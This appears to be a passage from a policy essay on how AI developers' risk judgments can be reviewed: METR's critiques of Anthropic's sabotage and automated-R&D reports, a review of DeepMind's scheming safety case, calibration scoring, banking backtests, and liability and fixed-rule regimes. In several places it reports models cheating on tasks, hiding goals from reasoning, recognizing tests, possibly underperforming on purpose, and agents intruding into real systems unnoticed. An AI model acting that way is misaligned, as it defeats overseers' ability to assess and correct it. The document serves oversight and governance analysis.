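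In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the claim about complex tasks and mostly agreed with the other two. It objected that a model might conceal a bad goal without mentioning it in its chain of thought, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so. Anthropic had initially indicated that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also thought that Opus 4 might recognize tests without reasoning about them in writing, which would make its good behavior in those tests less reassuring. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

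In February 2026, Anthropic again concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR objected mainly that Anthropic's tests of the model's behavior might have missed serious problems, because the model might have recognized the tests and because METR knew of some bad behavior that they had not caught. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not searched for cheating in exactly the same way for both models.

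METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. But three had originally answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. They reconsidered or clarified their answers only after Anthropic contacted them, and METR worried that the contact had pressured them.

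After Anthropic revised the report, METR reviewed it again and dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, but changed its opinion on only one of Anthropic's four general claims. The table shows whether METR agreed with each claim in the original and revised reports.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Original report | Revised report |
|---|---|---|
| Its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
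| Its tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning, together with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Agree | Agree |
| The overall risk of sabotage is very low but not negligible | Agree | Agree |

METR published both reviews and recommends that readers use the review of the original report (METR, 2026). A reader who saw only the second review would credit Anthropic with fixes that METR had prompted. For the 2025 pilot, METR had published only a review of the final draft. It disclosed in a footnote that an earlier version of its review had listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, compared with 3 and 9 in the published version.

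### An agreed conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR gave its harshest assessment in its third project. In a section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on the same survey of 16 employees.

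METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies a basic flaw in the survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they could all have chosen this answer. The survey therefore could not show whether they thought the chance was above or below 10%, the point at which the developer in the earlier example should act. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

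The survey also asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR learned that Anthropic had counted one of them as thinking the model was below the threshold, although that person had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer.

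METR also disputed that the conclusion followed from the survey. A model that cannot entirely replace a researcher might still run all the experiments while people choose the direction, which could greatly speed up AI progress. Anthropic also had not argued explicitly that AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true but had not investigated it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

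METR published separate reviews of the original report and of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, mainly the correction of a missing answer. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because there were no credible reports of the model automating a relevant field after months of public use.

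METR's later evidence supports the conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of this kind. It does not show that Anthropic had good grounds for that conclusion in February, because the company could not have known how months of public use would turn out. Under the look-back rule, a reviewer assessing Anthropic's judgment should leave out any evidence the company could not have obtained at the time. A reviewer deciding whether to restrict the model should still use all the evidence.

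Public use is also better evidence for some conclusions than for others. If Opus 4.6 could have automated a whole field of research, some of its many users would probably have noticed and said so. A few weeks without reported problems are much weaker evidence about whether a model would sabotage its developer in a rare situation. METR still acknowledged that it would have been less confident about the sabotage risk without those weeks of public use.

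These reviews only partly re-perform the judgment, because METR mostly tested Anthropic's arguments and added its own evidence. It came closer to an independent assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such reviews are not yet routine. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

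### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

METR could ask Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. A team with much less contact with the developer examined a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way when the company used it internally. It argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have a basic understanding of its own situation, and it used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both abilities.

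*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review on which six people spent about a day a week for three months. They worked out for themselves how a model inside the company could cause severe harm and compared their answer with DeepMind's, but did not rerun DeepMind's tests. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the safety case, so the reviewers had to choose a definition, which included any single incident that caused losses above $1 billion.

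They disputed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In each case, ordinary controls failed to stop one bad change, and nobody had to hide it.

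The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion limit. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, whereas its safety case concerned deliberate scheming. But a scheming model could also make one bad change that looked like an ordinary mistake. Such a model might not need exceptional stealth, so evidence that Gemini lacked it would not be enough to show that Gemini was safe.

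The reviewers also found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. For instance, the model might have underperformed deliberately, or had access to more tools after deployment.

The reviewers did not show Gemini to be dangerous, but they found that DeepMind's published argument for its conclusion fell well short of what a high-stakes deployment decision would require. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the argument for such a decision or meant it as exploratory research, and the reviewers acknowledged that its gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They also argued that no set of model tests would be sufficient without evidence about the developer's processes and organization. On this view, re-performance should supplement process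 review rather than replace it.

### What a less informed reviewer can find

One objection is that the developer knows its model far better than any reviewer. It has seen the training data and the results of thousands of internal tests, while the reviewer may have only a few weeks and a limited set of documents. If the two disagree, the reviewer may well be wrong.

The METR reviews show that a reviewer can find important flaws without knowing more than the developer. METR could see, without needing to understand how Anthropic trained Opus 4.6, that a survey whose lowest answer covers 0% to 50% cannot establish a very low risk. Just by asking for details about training pressure, METR led Anthropic to discover that its first answer might be wrong. The DeepMind reviewers found their counterexamples in public records.

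Finding a flaw in an argument is easier than producing a better answer. The objection to having reviewers redo the judgment is strongest when they must estimate something independently, such as the most a model could do with the best available tools. A reviewer with weaker tools than the developer's might underestimate the model and wrongly confirm that it is below a threshold. METR's decision not to investigate fields in which it lacked expertise was sensible, but it left part of Anthropic's argument without a thorough check. Auditors who lack expertise bring in specialists, and reviewers of AI systems could do the same if the developer gives them adequate access, though that access raises problems of trust and independence.

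Learning from the developer also makes it harder to stay independent of its views. The DeepMind team recommended that reviewers form their own view of the risks and of the weakest parts of the argument before reading the developer's. This guards against anchoring, but it takes time. A single round of comments took the team about four person-months. METR's review of the section on automated research took more than seven weeks, from March 6 to April 27, and Opus 4.6 was already in public use.

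Financial auditing does not prove that the approach works for frontier AI. Auditors test loan losses against long records of whether borrowers repaid, and AI reviewers have nothing comparable for catastrophes. Even in accounting, evidence is still being collected. In its *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026), the international board that issued ISA 540 asked for views on the standard's impact, more than seven years after issuing the standard.

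### When the acceptable range is too wide

Critics also argue that a reviewer's range may be so wide that almost any answer falls inside it. In the loan example, the auditor accepted anything from $10 million to $17.5 million. If a difference of $3 million would matter to investors, the range was two and a half times that size. The bank could choose the lowest figure every year and stay within the range, although a check for bias over several years might catch this.

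The problem is likely to be worse for frontier AI because there is less evidence to narrow the range, and reviewers may also disagree with one another. Developers and reviewers often avoid numbers. Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible", but they did not give a probability. One of them could have meant 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000. To compare two judgments properly, a reviewer needs both to be precise enough to show any disagreement.

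When a reviewer finds a wide range of estimates reasonable, how much the review can catch depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a developer estimates a 5% probability that its model is above a threshold, and it should add safeguards if the probability exceeds 10%. A reviewer concludes that anything from 2% to 30% is reasonable. If the reviewer must accept any estimate within that range, the developer passes. But if the developer must show that the probability is below 10%, it fails, because estimates above 10% are also reasonable.

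The stricter rule gives developers a reason to gather better evidence, since they can avoid the extra safeguards only by narrowing the range. It will also lead them to restrict some harmless models, particularly while tests are poor. The EU's rules are only partly this strict. A reviewer's range of 2% to 30% could undermine a provider's justification for calling a risk acceptable, yet still be too uncertain to raise the "serious and substantiated concern" that the Commission needs before it can request mitigation.

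## The case for judging by results

If a developer puts a risk at 5% and a reviewer considers any estimate from 2% to 30% acceptable, they may never settle by argument whether 5% was right. Supporters of results review would look at what happens next. A company can write persuasive reasons for a bad decision that a less informed reviewer may accept, but good writing does not change how often the predicted events occur.

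Some supporters would score a developer's predictions over many decisions. Others would make the developer pay for any harm its models cause, however careful it was, so that nobody has to decide whether it judged well.

### Scoring many predictions together

One correct prediction doesn't show that the evidence behind it was adequate. Anthropic reached the right conclusion about Opus 4.6 and automated research on evidence that METR (2026) considered inadequate. Over many predictions, though, relying on weak evidence should lead to errors.

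A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. If a developer gives each of 100 events a 10% chance and 25 of them happen, the developer has almost certainly been underestimating the risk. A result that high would occur less than once in 10,000 times if the events were independent and each really had a 10% chance.

A calibration check can reveal a bias that a step-by-step review misses. The developer who chose four low factors got an estimate about 24% of what the most likely values would give. If those values were right, events the developer rated 5% likely would happen about 21% of the time. A reviewer with enough cases could see the gap without knowing which factors were too low.

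But a forecaster can be calibrated and still be little help. Suppose 10 of 100 safeguards will fail an outside test. Developer A gives every safeguard a 10% chance of failing. Developer B gives 20 of them a 50% chance and the rest no chance, and all 10 failures are among those 20. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Developer B has narrowed the possible failures to 20 safeguards.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both qualities. For each prediction, the reviewer subtracts the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Developer A scores 0.09 and Developer B scores 0.05.

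Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The table shows the choices of a developer who privately thinks a safeguard has a 10% chance of failing.

| Reported probability | Score if it fails | Score if it holds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.100 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0925 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.100 |
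| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. The incentive to report honestly depends on the squaring. If the reviewer averaged the plain differences instead, this developer would expect 0.18 for honestly reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting 0%, so it would get the best score by reporting no risk.

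Scores only influence developers that care about them. A company that expects to earn a lot from a release would accept a slightly worse score unless a regulator attached consequences to it.

### The traffic-light test for banks

Banking supervisors attached such consequences in the 1990s. They let banks use their own risk models to calculate the capital required against trading losses. Because holding capital is costly, a bank has a reason to underestimate its risk, much as a developer has a reason to find its model safe. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out a test comparing banks' estimates with their results.

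Each day, the bank estimates a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days. Every quarter, it counts the "exceptions", the days in the past 12 months when it lost more than the estimate. Twelve months contain about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions. The count puts the model in one of three zones, which determine what happens to the multiplier in the bank's capital requirement, normally 3.

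| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | None |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | Multiplier rises by 0.40 to 0.85 unless the bank shows that its model is sound |
| Red | 10 or more | Multiplier rises by 1, and supervisors presume that the model is faulty |

The Committee used three zones because no single cut-off works well. The next table shows how often a model would pass if supervisors rejected it at five exceptions or at ten. A model's true coverage is the share of days on which losses stay within its estimate.

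| True coverage | Passes with a cut-off of five | Passes with a cut-off of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | Nearly 100% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.5% |

With a cut-off of five, supervisors would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models and pass 43.9% of models that cover only 98% of days. With a cut-off of ten, they would almost never reject an accurate model, but they would pass most of the moderately bad ones. These models understate risk by more than their coverage suggests. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, an accurate estimate is nearly 25% larger than one that covers 97% of days. The Committee described the chance of accepting an inaccurate model in the green zone as small, which is hard to reconcile with the 43.9% figure.

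In the yellow zone, the bank has the burden of proof and should document and explain each exception. Supervisors treat a wrong formula or an unreported position as more serious than a burst of volatility that nearly every bank's model would have missed. The Basle Committee wrote that it had no interest in penalizing banks "solely for bad luck". Supervisors therefore use the number of exceptions to decide which models to examine, and in doubtful cases they examine the model before deciding what to do.

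The Committee admitted that the test has limited power to tell good models from bad ones, but preferred it to a standard based purely on judgment. The current rules from the Bank for International Settlements keep the three zones, and the middle one is called amber.

Changes made after an estimate can also distort the comparison. Traders buy and sell during the day, so a bank's final profit or loss partly reflects positions that its model never assessed. The Committee urged banks to also calculate what they would have gained or lost if their positions had not changed. A reviewer of an AI developer would have the same difficulty if the company predicted how often its safeguards would fail and then improved them. Testing an unchanged copy of the model with its original safeguards would be a fairer check of the prediction.

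### What a clean record shows about rare harms

A bank's model makes 250 testable predictions a year, and even an accurate one has a few exceptions. Frontier developers make far fewer releases, and serious incidents should be rare. If a developer makes 20 releases, each with a 1% chance of a serious incident, the probability of no serious incidents is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If the chance is 5% per release, the probability falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

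A clean record is therefore only about 2.3 times as likely if the risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 5%. A reviewer who began undecided between the two should end up about 70% confident in 1%. A single incident among the 20 releases would favor 5% by about the same margin. The reviewer would need 73 clean releases to favor 1% by 20 to 1, and more than 330 to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100 with the same confidence.

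Even these numbers are optimistic, because they depend on the releases being alike, and each new model is usually more capable than the last. Twenty harmless releases of models that could not carry out a cyberattack are little evidence that releasing a model that can will also be harmless.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every incident. Anthropic's agents broke into real systems during tests in 2026, but the earliest case, in April, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar (2026). Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Zvi notes that the agents had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, which included three real intrusions. A reviewer who checked Anthropic's record in June would have found it clean. If outsiders learn of only half of all serious incidents,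 20 releases with no known incident favor a rate of 1% per release over 5% by only 1.5 to 1.

The Brier score gives developers little reason to be honest about such small risks. A developer who believes that a risk is 1% but reports zero worsens its expected score by only 0.0001. The logarithmic score, another common formula, gives an infinitely bad score to a forecaster who called an event impossible, but the reviewer still has to wait for the event to happen.

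### Scoring predictions about nearer events

Developers could instead predict events that happen sooner and more often than disasters. The table uses invented probabilities to turn four typical claims into predictions that a reviewer could score.

| Claim in words | Prediction a reviewer could score | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold | 5% chance that it solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks with any method published in the next six months | Few researchers may try |
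| The safeguards are hard to bypass | 15% chance that outside testers find a severe jailbreak within 90 days | The developer may hire weak testers |
| Monitoring has no serious gaps | 10% chance that an audit this year finds a gap that lasted over a week | Auditors may look in the wrong place |
| More dangerous models are some way off | 30% chance that a model crosses the next threshold by the end of 2027 | The developer can delay the test |

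A few dozen predictions like these for each release would soon let a reviewer measure calibration. The EU's Code already requires forecasts similar to the one in the last row.

Developers shouldn't choose the questions alone, because they could pick easy ones. Even good questions become less useful as models improve. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, anyone can predict that its successor will too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in ability.

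Skill at these predictions also may not carry over to rare disasters. A developer may predict jailbreak rates accurately and still misjudge whether a jailbreak would help someone build a weapon. Bad scores are therefore more informative than good ones, because a reviewer has little reason to trust a company with the harder task of estimating the risk of a catastrophe if it cannot predict the results of its own tests.

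### What Anthropic publishes about its own judgments

Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks from its models, but its main conclusions are hard to score. In the closing section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called the risk "low" for each main threat it considered. It added in a footnote that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages and sometimes reasons informally. A reviewer cannot check whether "low" risks happen as often as predicted, because "low" is not a specific frequency.

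In the change log for its scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its risk reports "quantify risk", which overstates what ratings like these do. However, the company has acknowledged that it may need numbers. When it reviewed the policy's first year in October 2024, it admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish a safety margin that the policy required. It had relied partly on rough predictions, and it wrote that "quantitative predictions may become necessary".

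That review mostly listed departures from the policy, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. The review was closer to a check of adherence than of results, since the company did not compare its earlier risk estimates with later evidence.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires the company to discuss, in each risk report, notable changes from the safeguards it described in the last one. The company must also revisit decisions it made between reports to use powerful new models internally, explaining how it made them and whether they still "appear reasonable" given what it has learned since. The February report was the first of its kind, so it had no such decisions to revisit.

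This partly reviews results, because the new information could include an incident. But Anthropic assesses its own decisions, and the policy does not require it to score earlier predictions. About once a year, an outside reviewer must check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but under the policy that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals and promises to grade its progress. In April 2026, it reported that it had met two of them: launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. An outsider could in principle check such claims, but they concern work the company controls. A developer could meet every goal and still be badly wrong about how dangerous its models are.

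### Near misses

In August 2026, Anthropic revised an earlier risk rating after it discovered a near miss, an event that could have led to serious harm but apparently did not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters and the logging, so staff could find suspicious messages only by searching the raw transcripts.

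Anthropic used one of its models to search every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the safety tests and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A reviewer who counted only harms would have found none. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely, and it now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". Accountants would probably call the original rating an error rather than just an estimate that needed updating, because Anthropic could have discovered its own setting. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February assessment.

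Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters. Suppose one in 100 outages of a certain kind leads to serious harm. A developer with ten such outages has run about a 10% risk of serious harm, even if none of them did any. But the reviewer has to estimate that one-in-100 rate, which takes much the same judgment that counting outcomes was meant to avoid.

A developer that looks harder will find more near misses. Anthropic searched for this gap and published what it found, while a rival that never looked would appear to have a better record. If regulators punish developers for the number of near misses they report, developers will be discouraged from looking. It would be fairer to penalize developers for hiding near misses or failing to search for them, and to compare companies only on the near misses that outside testers find with similar effort.

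### Pooling developers' records

A reviewer could also combine the records of several companies. Five developers with 20 clean releases each would have 100 between them, a record about 62 times as likely if the risk per release is 1% as if it is 5%. But the combined record only shows the average risk, and one company's could be much higher. If four developers ran a risk of 0.5% per release and the fifth ran 3%, the average would be 1%, and the fifth would still have a 54% chance of a clean record after 20 releases.

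Failures at different companies may also have the same cause. A new jailbreak might work on every developer's models, and a reviewer who counted each failure as a separate incident would overstate the evidence. The Basle Committee recognized a similar problem in banking, where a sudden change in the markets can produce many exceptions at once. It allowed supervisors to respond differently in such cases, though only in extraordinary circumstances.

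Pooling works better when the reviewer is testing a method that all the developers use. For example, if several companies rely on the same laboratory quiz to judge whether their models could help a novice, their combined experience could show whether the quiz predicts real help.

### Making developers pay regardless of care

Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 applying this rule to advanced AI, arguing that training and deploying it is an abnormally dangerous activity. American law already applies this rule to activities such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

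The advantage of judging by results is that nobody has to audit the developer's judgment. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and a $5 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would save the developer $10 million in expected damages, so it has a reason to buy it. No regulator needs to know either probability, because the developer, which is best placed to estimate them, bears the cost of getting them wrong. The developer also has a reason to develop safeguards that no regulator has thought to require.

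Strict liability can seem unfair to a careful developer with bad luck. In the earlier example, it would make developers pay for the 2 of the 22 incidents that careful releases caused. Supporters can reply that a developer can owe compensation without being to blame. The developer chose to run the risk and would have kept the profits if nothing had gone wrong, while the victims had no say. If each incident did the same damage, the careless developers, who caused the other 20, would also pay ten times as much in total.

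Courts might not adopt the rule without new legislation. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, but note that courts rarely add activities to the list. Courts also typically refuse to impose strict liability on manufacturers for dangerous objects that have left their control. That limit would fit a model anyone can download better than one the developer runs on its own servers.

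### Harms that are too large, hard to trace or slow to reach court

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could cause $200 billion in damage, and a safeguard would cut the chance of this from 2% to 1%. The safeguard is worth $2 billion to the public but only $200 million to the company's owners, who can lose at most $20 billion. If the safeguard costs $500 million, the owners have no financial reason to buy it. Judges also sometimes limit damages for very large harms because they consider enormous liability unfair.

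Weil would respond by making developers pay for the largest risks before a catastrophe happens. When a model caused a smaller harm that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the danger the developer had created. Suppose a release had a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, which is an expected cost of $10 million, and a 1% chance of causing a smaller harm of a related kind. If the court added $1 billion whenever the smaller harm occurred, the developer would expect to pay the full $10 million. But the court would have to estimate the one-in-a-million chance, so for the largest risks someone would again have to redo the developer's judgment.

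Weil also supports compulsory insurance, which would reintroduce an audit because an insurer would want to know how the developer manages its risks before setting a price. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe in *Catastrophic Liability* how insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly look at a nuclear operator's governance as a whole, not just at whether it met the minimum rules. An insurer has a strong reason to be accurate, since it loses money if it underestimates the risk, but it would have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

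Victims also have to prove that the developer's conduct caused their injury. Someone who loses a bank password to a criminal may never learn that the criminal used AI, let alone which model. If victims can trace only a quarter of the damage to its source, the developer will expect to pay for only a quarter of it. Other harms, such as interference in an election, may not involve the physical injury or property damage that courts are used to compensating.

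Lawsuits can take years or even decades, by which time a developer may have replaced the model many times. Most viable claims end in a settlement, so they produce no ruling that other companies could learn from. A regulator who has to decide this month whether a model can stay on the market cannot wait for a verdict. For these reasons, van der Merwe and colleagues consider liability a useful supplement to regulation, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

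### Negligence and protection from lawsuits

Existing American law mostly relies on negligence, under which a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. The court therefore has to review the developer's process, although only after someone has been harmed. It will usually treat a breach of safety regulations or industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. If a criminal misused the model, the court may also ask whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse. A developer would find it hard to deny this if its own safety framework describes that kind of misuse.

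Following common practice is not always a defense. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly lacked one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse a weak safeguard merely by showing that its competitors' safeguards were equally weak.

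Careful developers fare better under negligence than under strict liability, but their victims fare worse, because the victims bear the cost of any accident that reasonable care would not have prevented. Negligence also gives developers less reason to take precautions that a court is unlikely to ask about. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on how well courts can recognize reasonable care in a field with few standards.

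Some proposals would limit lawsuits in return for more oversight beforehand. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that governments authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete, and government oversight is meant to stop them from doing so by being lenient. The protection would probably not cover an accident like the 2026 breach, which no customer caused.

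Certification gives developers legal certainty and could catch mistakes before anyone is hurt. But it makes the system depend on the certifier's judgment. If the certifier approves inadequate safeguards, the victims of misuse cannot sue the developer over them, so a review of results can no longer correct a failed review of process. Where the law gives developers no such protection, courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislators may change this, but urge them to be careful.

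A cap on damages would preserve more of the incentive to avoid accidents than full protection from liability would. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues suggest that certified AI developers could receive a similar cap. Developers would still pay for smaller accidents and for part of any larger one, but the public would bear losses above the cap.

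## The case for fixed rules instead of judgment

Certifiers, insurers and courts have to decide whether a developer was careful enough. Legislators could spare them much of this work by writing fixed rules instead of broad requirements such as "adequate safeguards". For example, a law could forbid the release of any model that solves more than 60 of 100 named hacking tasks unless the developer has installed every protection on a specified list. A reviewer would only have to check the model's score and whether the listed protections were installed.

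The main argument for fixed rules is that a developer with a lot to gain from a release should not decide what "reasonable" or "sufficient" means. In February, OpenAI interpreted an unclear passage of its own framework in the way that let it skip a set of safeguards. OpenAI may have been sincere, but a company tends to find the interpretation that benefits it natural, and a reviewer can seldom prove that it was insincere.

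Rules also make breaches easier to prove. If a company had to report an incident by day 15 and reported it on day 20, the regulator needs only those two dates. Proving that safeguards were inadequate requires experts, access to the model and an account of how attackers work, so a regulator with a small budget may never bring such a case.

Finally, rules tell companies in advance what the law forbids. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complained in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on criteria it had not specified. A developer in that position cannot plan its safety work around the requirements.

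### Minimum standards set by the government

ARI made that complaint in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for a federal law. Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but these would have to meet minimum standards set by a federal regulator. The regulator would update the standards periodically but could never lower the level of safety they provide. It would draw on industry practice but not be bound by it, so developers could not keep the standards low by collectively doing little.

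The blueprint's clearest fixed rule determines who must comply. The law would cover any developer that has started training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. In *The Frontier Scenario*, ARI's fictional account of the law in action, staff at a company called Unicorn AI can work out for themselves that the law applies to their company.

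Under most of the blueprint, someone would still have to judge what is adequate, but it would be government examiners instead of a company that profits from the answer. The examiners would check both whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework met the federal standards. Private firms might eventually help with the first check, but ARI would never let the government delegate the second.

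Under another fixed rule in the blueprint, a developer should halt further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. The developer in the earlier example, whose reviewer considered any risk from 2% to 30% reasonable, would have to wait. This protects the public while the experts argue, but an overcautious official could stop a harmless model by raising a weak objection. The fictional law limits this danger by giving government testers 30 days, with extensions only for cause. If they find nothing, the company may proceed.

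Other advocates would bar the largest developers from releasing any model until an independent auditor finds that it meets an external standard. They argue that a company that delays a release alone falls behind its competitors, whereas a common requirement holds everyone to the same conditions. The ban on unapproved releases would be a fixed rule, but approval would still require judgment, because the auditor would have to assess a safety case, and someone would first have to decide which harms are tolerable at what probability.

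### How long a rule has to last

Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. For example, if a law had required the OpenAI biology test in which a variable name gave away the answer, OpenAI would have had to keep using it until the law changed. ARI's threshold has a similar weakness, because more efficient training lets developers reach the same ability with less computing power. ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. A definition based on capabilities would track the danger better, but companies could no longer tell from their accounts whether a model counts as frontier.

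Whether a rule is worth writing depends partly on how often reviewers will use it before it expires. The law professor Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply. In a hypothetical example, a good testing rule costs $5 million to develop and reduces the cost of each review from $400,000 under a general standard to $50,000. The rule saves $350,000 per review, so it recovers its development cost by the 15th review.

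With five developers each making four releases a year, the rule would break even after nine months. It would save a net $9 million if it lasted two years, but lose $1.5 million if it became obsolete after six months. These figures exclude the cost of wrong decisions, which could be far larger. Still, they show why a rule about keeping records may last long enough to be worthwhile when a rule naming a particular test does not.

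### Why reviews of judgment produce rules anyway

Even if legislators choose principles, the companies they regulate may ask for rules. In a 2003 report to Congress on whether American accounting should rely more on principles, the SEC's staff found that companies and auditors tend to seek detailed guidance and bright lines, partly because they fear that regulators will not accept judgments made in good faith. Each new line raises questions about cases close to it, which lead to more guidance. By March 2003, a task force set up in 1984 to answer such questions had considered 434 issues. The guidance on derivatives alone exceeded 800 pages.

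A number can also become a rule without anyone adopting it. The SEC's staff noted that accountants often treated 50% ownership as the point at which a company must include another in its accounts, although the standard set no explicit threshold there. The same could happen with AI safety frameworks. If a regulator accepted one developer's safeguards with a refusal rate of 83%, other developers might reasonably conclude that 83% was enough.

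ARI expects disputes to produce rules and considers this desirable. In its fictional scenario, government testers get further on hacking tasks than the developer, Unicorn AI, did. They conclude that the model has crossed a threshold that the company had judged it to be just below. The company halts internal use of the model, improves its testing method and reruns its tests. A few months later, the regulator requires every developer to follow a minimum method for such tests.

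Rules that emerge this way at least answer questions that have come up in practice. But the companies with the most at stake may shape them. The SEC's staff observed that companies and auditors have direct and intense interests, while investors' interests are spread thinly, so investors have less reason to take part. The public has the same disadvantage in a technical argument about how to test an AI model.

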